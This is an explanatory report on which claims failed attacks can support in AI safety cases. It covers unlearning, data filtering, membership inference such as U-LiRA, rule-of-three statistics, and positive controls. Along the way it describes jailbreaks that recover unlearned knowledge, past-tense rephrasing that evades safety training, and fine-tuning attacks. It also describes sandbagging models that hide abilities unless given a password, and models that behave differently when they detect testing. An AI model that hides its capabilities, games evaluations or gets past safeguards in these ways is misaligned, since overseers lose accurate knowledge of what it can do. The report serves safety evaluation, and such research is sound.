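# Attack methods as evidence in AI safety cases: what membership inference, data extraction, fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks can certify

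## Safety cases and the attacks cited in them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry, and carmakers, hospitals and others have since adopted it. Assurance in many industries used to mean following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow the rules without properly assessing whether its system was safe. A safety case makes the company responsible for that assessment. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, state that a system is considered unsafe by default until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

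AI companies took an interest in safety cases around 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote versions of the idea into their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began sketching what a safety case might contain. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

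Much of the safety evidence that AI developers can offer is a record of failed attacks on their models. A developer might cite such attacks to support a claim that its model has forgotten some data, never learned a dangerous subject, or will not reveal what it has learned. Researchers designed many of these attacks for other purposes, such as exposing private records in training data or getting a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. How much a failed attack can certify depends on exactly what the developer is claiming and on how good the attack was.

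### The parts of a safety case

The top-level claim in a safety case is about an outcome. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the claim is that a model poses no unacceptable risk, where "unacceptable" means at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The claim covers only use through the developer's own service, with an AI monitor flagging suspicious activity. The sketch requires a new safety case once later improvements to the model pass a set margin.

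Nobody can test a claim that broad, so the author breaks it into sub-claims narrow enough to support with evidence. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. One method is decomposition, where the author lists the ways a model could help an attacker and argues that each poses no unacceptable risk. Another is substitution, where the author replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test. For example, "the model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities" becomes "the model failed this set of vulnerability-finding tasks". This depends on the tasks resembling real work, and Goemans and colleagues include that assumption in the argument as a claim that needs its own support. Attack evidence nearly always enters a safety case by substitution, as when the author replaces the claim that a model's knowledge is gone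 with the claim that certain attacks did not find it.

A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked table of them. One entry is that two inability claims rest on the same method of proxy testing, so what looks like two pieces of support is closer to one. An open defeater does not invalidate the case, but it shows where the case needs more evidence or a better argument.

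Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that safety cases for AI tend to rest on the developer having looked for problems at release and found none. The safety case for an aircraft, by contrast, rests on careful engineering decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one step in the argument. The criticism is fair for attack evidence, which consists entirely of looking for problems and finding none. It has less force where the developer can also point to a design decision, such as keeping dangerous documents out of the training data.

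### Inability arguments and safeguards arguments

*Safety Cases* (2024) sorts safety arguments into four kinds: the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, control measures prevent it from causing one, it behaves well even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The attacks discussed here are mainly relevant to the incapability and control arguments.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot do the harmful thing even with every safeguard switched off. Goemans and colleagues call this the simplest and best understood argument, and in 2024 they found that developers relied on it for most of their assurance. In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model could give harmful help but claims that users cannot get it to. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) build a complete example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards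 Against Misuse*. Capability tests show that the model in their example would give real help, which rules out an inability argument. A red team, meaning people with an incentive to break the safeguards, then tries to get a fixed set of harmful requests answered. The developer records how much time this takes and estimates how many would-be attackers would put in that much time. The conclusion is therefore about how much effort an attack takes, and it can hold even if the safeguards remove none of the model's knowledge.

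Leading developers reached the limits of inability arguments in 2025. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction, and that OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Unlearning and data filtering could restore an inability argument for one subject at a time, for example by removing a model's knowledge of virology while keeping it capable in other areas. These methods are most attractive for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot monitor or block how they are used on other people's computers.

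The damage a defeater does also depends on the kind of argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* notes that many defeaters in its table would be fatal to an inability argument on its own but matter less in a case that relies heavily on control measures.

### What unlearning, filtering and safeguards promise

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. Interest in it grew out of European privacy law, which lets people demand the deletion of their personal data. Write *D* for the training data, *F* for the forget set (the data to unlearn) and *R* for the retain set (everything else in *D*). Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as a match between two probability distributions:

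L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R)

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is a model trained from scratch on *R* alone, and L is the distribution of models that a procedure produces. The definition compares distributions because training is random, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. Retraining from scratch meets the standard by construction, but it is prohibitively expensive for a large model. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for GPT-4. The paper also describes a cheaper exact method, in which the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model for the affected shard.

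Inexact unlearning, which many papers call approximate, asks only that the two distributions be close:

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

for some chosen measure of distance and some tolerance τ. The developer adjusts the existing model, for instance by training it in reverse on the forget set or by damping the parameters most closely tied to that data, two of the mechanisms that *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) lists. Most such methods come without a usable proof that they meet any particular τ. Their developers usually fall back on experiments, Hayes and colleagues observe, and in particular on showing that privacy attacks no longer work.

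Yoon and colleagues object that much of what is now called "unlearning" does not aim to match a retrained model. Some methods make certain answers less likely, some scramble the model's internal processing of a topic, and others overwrite facts or teach the model to refuse. By contrast, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) suspect in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that interested parties often really want control over outputs. Both points can hold, as long as nobody reports successful output suppression as data removal.

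In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a subject before training, which is meant to keep the model from ever learning the subject. Some developers have cited filtering as a reason they can safely release a model's weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The institute tested filtering in protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against further training.

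Safeguards in the narrow sense leave a model's knowledge in place. Clymer and colleagues list refusal training, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, identity checks and account bans. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, also counts data filtering as a safeguard. The claim made for a safeguard in the narrow sense is only that users will not get the harmful help under the stated conditions of deployment. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter has to recognise a subject to block it, so the system as a whole probably still contains information about the subject even when the main model does not.

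### Four families of attack

Membership inference means guessing whether a given example was in a model's training data. Privacy researchers developed it to measure leaks, since knowing that a patient's record was used to train a model of some disease may reveal the patient's diagnosis. Unlearning researchers also use it, and count unlearning as successful if the attacker cannot tell unlearned examples from examples that were never in the training data.

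Data extraction gets a model to output passages of its training data. It works because models memorise some of their training text almost word for word. Researchers developed it to show that models could leak private or copyrighted material.

In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the model further to restore knowledge or behaviour that the developer removed or suppressed. Researchers have used such attacks to show how easily refusal training can be undone. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) notes that early unlearning work on image models also measured how quickly a model relearned a deleted task, to gauge how thorough the deletion was.

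A jailbreak is an input that makes a safeguarded model give help it is meant to refuse. Developers now run bug bounties that pay people for finding jailbreaks. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a method of altering any forbidden question so that the model answers it as fully as it would without safeguards.

### Three claims about one model

Suppose a developer wants a language model to lack certain virology knowledge, which appears in a few dozen research papers in the training data. The statement "the model no longer has this knowledge" could mean three things.

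A claim that papers have been removed from a model could mean that their influence is gone. The test is to compare the model with a retrained baseline, which is a model trained from scratch without the papers. The developer succeeds if nobody can tell the two apart.

The claim that a model lacks some knowledge could mean that the knowledge is absent from the weights, whatever its source. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines this absence precisely. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the weights after training and *U* the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if and only if the unlearned weights and the answer have zero mutual information, I(U(θ); Y) = 0. The paper's example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be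 predictably different. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

It could instead mean that a stated attacker, with stated access, time and money, cannot reach the knowledge. This claim is meaningless until the developer describes the attacker.

The table sets four ways of building the virology model against the claims, with two attackers for the reach claim.

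| How the developer built the model | Papers' influence gone? | Knowledge absent from the weights? | Out of reach for someone who only types questions? | Out of reach for someone who can fine-tune the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the papers, with textbooks on the same subject left in | Yes | No | No | No |
| Filtering out all virology before training | Yes, if the filter caught the papers | Perhaps, unless other data let the model work it out | Often, unless the user supplies the material | Depends on the attacker's data and computing power |
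| Training on everything, then inexact unlearning | Not guaranteed | Often no | Often yes | Usually no |
| Training on everything, then refusal training and classifiers | No | No | Yes, while the safeguards hold | No |

Retraining without the papers is the gold standard for the influence claim but may not support the absence claim at all. Bogen and colleagues give an example from image generation. The developers of CommonCanvas trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model can still draw something very like him because the data included people's personal photographs of the character. Virology facts also appear in more than one place. Barez and colleagues add that a model may rebuild a deleted capability by recombining harmless knowledge it kept.

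The absence claim can be true when the influence claim is false. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model retrained without the material may still give partly correct answers about it, so a model that can't answer any questions about it, or refuses them all, differs visibly from that baseline. Influence can also remain after the facts are removed. In their example, a developer trains a model on unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics and then makes it unable to answer those particular problems, but the model keeps the general skill it gained from them.

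A model can still use knowledge that is absent from its weights if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data without biothreat-related text and found that they could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues more generally that a capable model can reason about whatever a user pastes in, so "even exact unlearning schemes are not enough" to regulate the model's output. An attacker who already has the virology papers may need the model only to explain them.

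Inexact unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. Deeb and Roger took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. For facts learned in the original training, the models regained at least 88% of their earlier accuracy under every unlearning method tested. Questioning the models without retraining them might not have revealed this knowledge.

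### Why success and failure weigh differently

One successful attack is enough to show that knowledge is within an attacker's reach. If a tester with a laptop gets the model to explain the forbidden virology in an afternoon, anyone with the same means could do so too, even if many other attacks fail. The tester has to show that the answer came from the model, because a fine-tuning attack might have taught it or a long prompt might have contained it. This is why Deeb and Roger fine-tuned on one set of facts and tested on another. A successful attack also refutes only the claims it tests. A jailbreak that draws out the virology shows that the knowledge was in the weights, but not that the deleted papers put it there, since a model retrained without those papers might answer just as well.

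An attack can fail because the model lacks the knowledge, but also because the attack was weak, the budget was too small, or the tester was unlucky. One example is RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activations on harmful topics. As Deeb and Roger recount, small classifiers trained to read knowledge from the activations of RMU models had poor accuracy, and the models held up well against many automated attacks, but handwritten jailbreaks then extracted the information. A safety case that cited the earlier failed attacks as proof of removal would have been false even before those jailbreaks were found. Hayes and colleagues found the same pattern with membership inference, where unlearning methods that looked private under the field's usual attacks did much worse against a stronger attack tailored to each example.

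A failed attack becomes evidence when there is reason to think it would have worked on a flawed model. AISI accordingly requires a safety case that relies on a red team's failure to also argue that the team was capable and had good incentives. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) similarly states that the security guarantee of unlearning is only as strong as the class of adversary used to test it. The next section calculates how many failures it takes to rule out a given success rate.

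Anthropic's bug bounties have drawn hundreds of participants, but in a February 2026 goal, now archived in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company wrote that it might in future face attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate. The goal was to build an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the bounty participants combined. By October, Anthropic had built an automated red-teaming system, compared it with that year's bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers, and declared the goal met.

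Comparison models can also help test unlearning. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that confines what a model learns from chosen data to a part that the developer can switch off. The researchers switched off the part for Harry Potter and then fine-tuned the model on a little Harry Potter text. The model relearned the material at about the same pace as one that had never seen the books, whereas a standard model that had unlearned the books after training recovered the material within a few steps. The standard model's quick recovery shows that the attack could detect hidden knowledge, so its failure against the new design is some evidence that little such knowledge remained in the rest of the model.

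## How much a failed attack proves

Suppose a tester sends a model 520 different harmful requests and gets no harmful answer. The model might still give one occasionally. To see how often, write *p* for the chance that a single attempt succeeds and *n* for the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, the upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

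(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 520 failed attempts with no successes, the limit is 0.57%, or about one success in 174 attempts.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this rule for doctors in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* It is known as the rule of three or the zero-failure bound. Here, a "failure" is a successful attack on the system. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on one such series.

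The upper limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later risk calculations in order to be conservative may backfire. It recommends combining the data with what the tester already had reason to believe.

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that the success rate is below some threshold p₀, which takes about 3/p₀ attempts with no successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* works out this test in detail. It includes a version that stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient, which needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. The paper also corrects for testing many capabilities at once. With 20 capabilities, the simplest correction divides the 5% error allowance by 20, which raises the limit for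 each from 3/n to about 6/n. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few attempts to support the policy claims based on them.

### Comparing a flawed model with a sound one

Because a clean run may only mean that the attack was poor, the tester needs to know how likely the same result would have been if the model had the flaw, and how likely if it did not. Let q₁ be the attack's success rate against a flawed model and q₀ its success rate against a sound one. A run of *n* independent attempts fails completely against the flawed model with probability (1 − q₁)^n, and against the sound model with probability (1 − q₀)^n. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of the null result:

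Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is flawed, given the test result, equal the odds before the test multiplied by Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten. Statisticians often convert the ratio to bits by taking its logarithm to base 2 and dropping the sign. Each bit of evidence from a null result halves the odds, and the bits from independent attempts add.

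Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this ratio to calculate how much evidence clean results on AI safety benchmarks provide. The widely used benchmark AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts. Suppose a flawed model would answer 1% of such prompts harmfully and a sound model half as many. A run with no harmful answers then provides 3.8 bits of evidence against a flaw, and a tester who started at even odds would now put the chance of a flaw at about 7%. If the flawed model's rate is only 0.1%, and the sound model's is again half that, the same result provides 0.38 bits and the tester's estimate falls only to 44%. The table also gives Kaur's figures for rarer harms.

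| Harm rate of the flawed model (the sound model has half) | Chance that the flawed model passes all 520 prompts | Evidence from a clean run | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.8 bits | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.38 bits | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.038 bits | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.004 bits | 460,514 |

How far the odds need to fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds of a flaw are below 1 in 100. Starting from even odds, that takes 915 clean prompts when the suspected rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

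A skilled attack can supply the same evidence with far fewer tests. Suppose a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of flawed systems and 10% of sound ones. One failure then provides 3.17 bits of evidence that a system is sound, which a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match at a suspected rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead breaks 90% of both flawed and sound systems, its failure provides no evidence. If it breaks 90% of flawed systems and 85% of sound ones, five failures in a row provide 2.92 bits, less than one failure of the first campaign. These rates are illustrative, but they show that testers can't determine how much evidence a failed attack provides from the attack success rate (the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful) on flawed models alone.

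Kaur also uses the formula to argue that critics of benchmarks have gone too far. At a suspected rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because both results favour the sound model at that rate. A flawed model would have produced about five harmful answers, so even a run with one is reassuring. The suspected rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for one harmful answer to point to a flaw and still carry less evidence than a clean run.

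### Choosing a positive control

To estimate q₁, the tester has to run the same attack on a positive control, a model known to have the flaw. Kaur observes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them.

The control should have the flaw that the safety case denies, concealed about as well as it might be in the real model. For an unlearning claim, the control should still have the knowledge but not show it. The original model is a poor choice because ordinary questions will bring out its knowledge. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built models with concealed abilities to study sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during a test. They trained the models to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The password restored the models' performance, which proved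 that the ability was still there for an attack to find.

Training a flaw into a model can damage it in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose that a good control should show the target behaviour reliably, keep the original model's general abilities, and look natural in its writing and internal activity. They checked 80 published models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule. On average, the models kept only 86% of the original's chat-quality score, and a classifier could often identify their written reasoning. One model, trained to answer only "yes" or "no", gave no explanation when an auditor asked for one, so the audit went worse than it would have on a less damaged model. Such damage makes an attack look weaker than it is. The training can also have the opposite effect by leaving an obvious trace in the model's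 internal activity, which makes the flaw unrealistically easy to find.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) show how large the problem can be. They gave small language models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, by several training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with a tool that interprets a model's internal activity. It succeeded 41.1% of the time on models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time on models that had picked up the quirk by imitating another model's answers. A tester who took these figures as q₁, with q₀ at zero, would count a single null result as 0.76 or 0.26 bits of evidence, depending on which models were available as controls. The tool was for inspecting models rather than attacking them,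 but I see no reason to expect attacks to avoid the problem.

Szablewski and colleagues advise testing on controls built in many different ways and giving no weight to the result from any single one. The number of trials also matters. If a campaign breaks the control five times out of five, the zero-failure calculation, applied in reverse, gives a lower limit on q₁ of 55%. With q₁ at that limit and q₀ at 10%, one failed campaign against the real model provides only about one bit of evidence. Taking q₁ as 100% would make Λ zero, so the same failure would count as infinite evidence.

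### Choosing a sound baseline

For unlearning and data filtering, the natural choice of sound model is a baseline retrained without the material. Safeguards have no equivalent, because probably no deployed system resists every attack. For them, "sound" has to mean that the developer would accept the system's remaining risk, so q₀ will usually be above zero. Kaur considers q₀ the harder rate to estimate and suggests using an upper limit when nothing better is available, which can only understate the evidence. Ignoring q₀ treats it as zero, which overstates the evidence.

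Taylor and colleagues showed that a test can wrongly flag sound models. One team built five models, two of them sandbagging and three benign, and gave the benign ones distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team, not told which models were which, had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three benign models. When the researchers later trained the models on a single correct answer, both sandbaggers recovered their full performance, but some benign models improved too. Without the benign models, this training would have looked like a more reliable way to detect sandbagging than it was. Five models are far too few to estimate q₁ or q₀, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge.

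One baseline is not enough either. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models trained with the same recipe can have different weaknesses. Even on harmless prompts, refusal rates had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points across random seeds for the later stages of training, and 4.1 points across base models.

The tester should also check that the model still works. A model that refuses everything will pass any jailbreak test, and one that can no longer write sentences will pass any test of unlearning. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs produced by AI agents, calls a red-team result "uninterpretable" without this check. The screen refused none of 288 legitimate research requests, which by the zero-failure bound puts its rate of wrongful refusal below about 1%, but it flagged 6.8% of 605 clearly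 benign genes.

### Attempts that resemble each other

All these calculations assume independent attempts, and real tests seldom provide them. A tester may write 50 harmful requests and rephrase each in ten ways. If the model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so the 500 prompts contain less information than their number suggests. The usual correction gives an effective sample size:

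n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 prompts count as 500/5.5, or about 91. Putting 91 into the zero-failure bound raises the upper limit from 0.6% to 3.2%.

Kaur treats that last step only as a rough guide, because the correction was derived for variances, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own success rate. With the same 500 prompts and correlation, the limit under that model is about 2%. The shortcut gives too high a limit here, but the uncorrected figure is too low by a factor of more than three.

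Standard error bars don't measure the uncertainty that remains after a clean run, in which every attempt fails. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which are wider when results within a group move together. But the formula uses differences between scores, and a clean run has none, so the error bar shrinks to zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on small grouped tests and found that only a Bayesian model with the groups built in gave intervals of the right width at every sample size. Because the scores in a clean run don't vary, the tester can't estimate ρ from them either, but can estimate it from the positive control, where some attempts succeed.

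Measured correlations are often high. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Results on questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, so the whole benchmark is equivalent to about 130 independent questions. Repeating an attack is not much better than rephrasing it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), two separate runs of the same attack on an unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62 across harmful requests, so they mostly succeeded and failed on the same ones. At that correlation, any number of repeats on one request counts for at most 1/0.62, or about 1.6, independent attempts. Repeated ratings by an AI judge are also correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between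 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

Kaur counts a human red team's whole campaign as one attempt, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last. A second attempt means starting again with a different person and no shared notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method by counting messages instead. Published results often leave unclear what counts as one attempt. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 stated that four of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response, but the company had sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The share of harmful responses, which is what matters to users, is therefore unknown. None of the nine such company documents that Kaur reviewed gave the correlation between results.

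### Rare harms, adaptive attackers and unfamiliar inputs

For the rarest harms, no practical number of attempts is enough. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds of a flaw if its suspected rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that systems capable of severe harm must typically be shown to have a failure probability of around one in a billion. Under the zero-failure bound, showing this would take three billion independent attempts without a failure.

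Testers can learn more from each prompt by measuring its probability of producing a harmful answer, which is often above zero even when the prompt appears to fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for each prompt, fitted a trend to the ten highest values, and extrapolated to the worst prompt expected in a much larger deployment. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This method improves on counting successes, but it requires that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones and that attackers do not adapt.

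Real attackers adapt, so an attack's failure in one setting is evidence about that setting and not much more. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) ran an automated jailbreak called PAIR with three instruction templates. Against the model Mistral-7B, the best template succeeded on 69% of prompts, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%.

Some flaws could also be rare in testing but common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested mostly on clear roads and sold to someone who drives in snow every day. Suppose one in 10,000 test inputs triggers a flaw, but half of real inputs do, and the flaw always causes harm. By Srivastava's bound, no method of estimating the real risk from 1,000 random tests can guarantee an average error below about 11 percentage points. If the trigger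 is hidden well enough, even 1,000 tests, each chosen using earlier answers, have at most a one-in-ten chance of hitting it. This is a worst case, and many real flaws leave clues that a good tester can follow.

Safety benchmarks differ measurably from ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real user requests and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The comparison does not show how well the benchmarks match the requests of actual attackers, for which Kaur knew of no large public collection. Small changes in wording can matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training. The model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, which Apollo Research's *The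 Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes as a growing problem. If it does, a success rate measured on the positive control will overstate what the attack could have found.

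## Membership inference as a test of unlearning

The standard for unlearning is a retrained baseline, and membership inference can measure how far an unlearned model falls short of it. Hayes and colleagues describe the test as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns a forget set from it, and flips a coin to decide whether to pick an example from the forget set or one that was never in the training data. The tester receives the example and the unlearned model and guesses whether the example came from the forget set. The tester also knows the training and unlearning procedures and can draw more data from the same source.

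If unlearning gives exactly the same distribution of models as retraining, no tester can do better than 50% in the long run. Accuracy reliably above 50% means unlearning left a trace. Accuracy near 50% could mean there is no trace, or the tester used a weak attack.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The usual starting point is LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). It was designed for ordinary membership inference, with no unlearning involved. Imagine all the models that someone might have trained with a given example, Q_in, and all those they might have trained without it, Q_out. For the model *f* under test, the likelihood ratio is:

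Λ = p(f | Q_in) / p(f | Q_out)

By a classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same rate of false alarms catches more members than one that sets a threshold on this ratio. Nobody can calculate the probability of a whole neural network, so LiRA reduces each model to one number, its confidence *p* in the example's correct label. The tester rescales it:

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

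The rescaling spreads out values close to 0 and 1, and across many models the rescaled values roughly follow a normal curve. The tester then needs to estimate only the mean and standard deviation of each of the two curves.

Hayes and colleagues adapted the attack to unlearning and called the result U-LiRA. It works as follows:

1. Train a reference model on data that includes the example, then unlearn the example with the method under test.
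2. Train another reference model on the same data without the example.
3. Record the rescaled confidence of both models in the example's correct label.
4. Repeat many times, then fit one normal curve to the scores from the unlearned models and another to the scores from the retrained ones.
5. Score the example on the model under test and compare the heights of the two curves at that score.

If the first curve has height *a* at that point and the second has height *b*, the probability that the example was in the training data is a / (a + b). This assumes even odds beforehand, as in the coin flip.

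Suppose the unlearned models' scores have a mean of 1, the retrained models' scores have a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The model under test scores 0.9. Leaving out a factor that the two curves share, their heights are:

a = exp(−(0.9 − 1)² / (2 × 0.5²)) ≈ 0.980

b = exp(−(0.9 − 0)² / (2 × 0.5²)) ≈ 0.198

The membership probability is 0.980 / 1.178, or about 0.83. Before scaling, the unlearned models are typically 73% confident in the right label, the retrained models 50%, and this model 71%. A tester who applied the rule to many models would guess correctly about 84% of the time.

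*WARP* (2025) points out that U-LiRA is in effect an adaptive attack, because the tester builds the reference models with the same unlearning algorithm and settings as the model under test. The attack therefore requires the developer's full recipe, and an outside auditor without it would have to run a weaker one.

### One rule for all examples

Before U-LiRA, most unlearning research relied on population attacks, which apply a single rule to every example. Typically, the tester trains a classifier to distinguish the model's outputs on some forgotten examples from its outputs on some never-seen ones, then tests it on the rest. A per-example attack such as U-LiRA fits a separate rule to each example.

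A hypothetical example shows how much a single rule can miss. Half the photographs in a forget set are hard and half are easy. All scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 around the means in the table.

| Half of the forget set | Mean score if never seen | Mean score after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Hard photographs, under-forgotten | 0 | 1 |
| Easy photographs, over-forgotten | 1 | 0 |

Unlearning has left the model too confident about the hard forgotten photographs and not confident enough about the easy ones. Pooled together, though, the forgotten photographs have exactly the same distribution of scores as comparable photographs the model never saw, so a population attack that uses only the score gets 50% accuracy. A per-example attack gets 84% on both halves by treating a high score as a sign of membership for the hard photographs and a low score as a sign of membership for the easy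 ones.

Real unlearning methods can end up in this situation because their developers tune them to averages. SCRUB, one of the best performers in Hayes and colleagues' tests, pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's while holding its other predictions steady. It stops when accuracy on the forget set is close to accuracy on similar unseen examples. In the invented case the averages already match, so a rule like this would stop the unlearning there.

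### The experiments of Hayes and colleagues

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier. Each copy learned from a random half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, so each photograph was in the training data of about 128 models. They then unlearned 40 different forget sets from each model, for a total of 10,240 runs. Each forget set held 200 photographs from a single class, a type of set that earlier work had found especially hard to protect against membership inference. The researchers discarded runs that failed the unlearning method's own success criteria. They used half of the models as targets and the other 128 as reference models for each curve.

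For comparison, the researchers ran the strongest population attack they could find. It had an advantage over U-LiRA because it learned from labelled outputs of the model it was attacking. Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB or with SPARSITY, which drives many of the model's weights towards zero, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times larger, so if the population attack scored 55%, U-LiRA would score between 60% and 65%. Unlearning had removed perhaps half or more of the original 28-point margin over guessing, but a developer who ran only the population attack would have thought nearly all of it was gone.

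Both attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) cites this to justify using attacks that need little compute when the aim is to show that one method improves on another. That is reasonable for choosing a method, but a safety case depends on how much trace of the data remains after unlearning, and the attack that needs less compute estimates this incorrectly.

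The averages also hid large differences between examples. Every method left some forgotten photographs easier to identify than they had been before unlearning. Results also varied by chance, as the researchers found when they made 100 unlearned models for one photograph, differing only in the order of the training data. U-LiRA usually identified the photograph as forgotten, with an average membership probability above 0.9, but it was wrong on ten of the models, so a developer who tests a single model could pass by luck.

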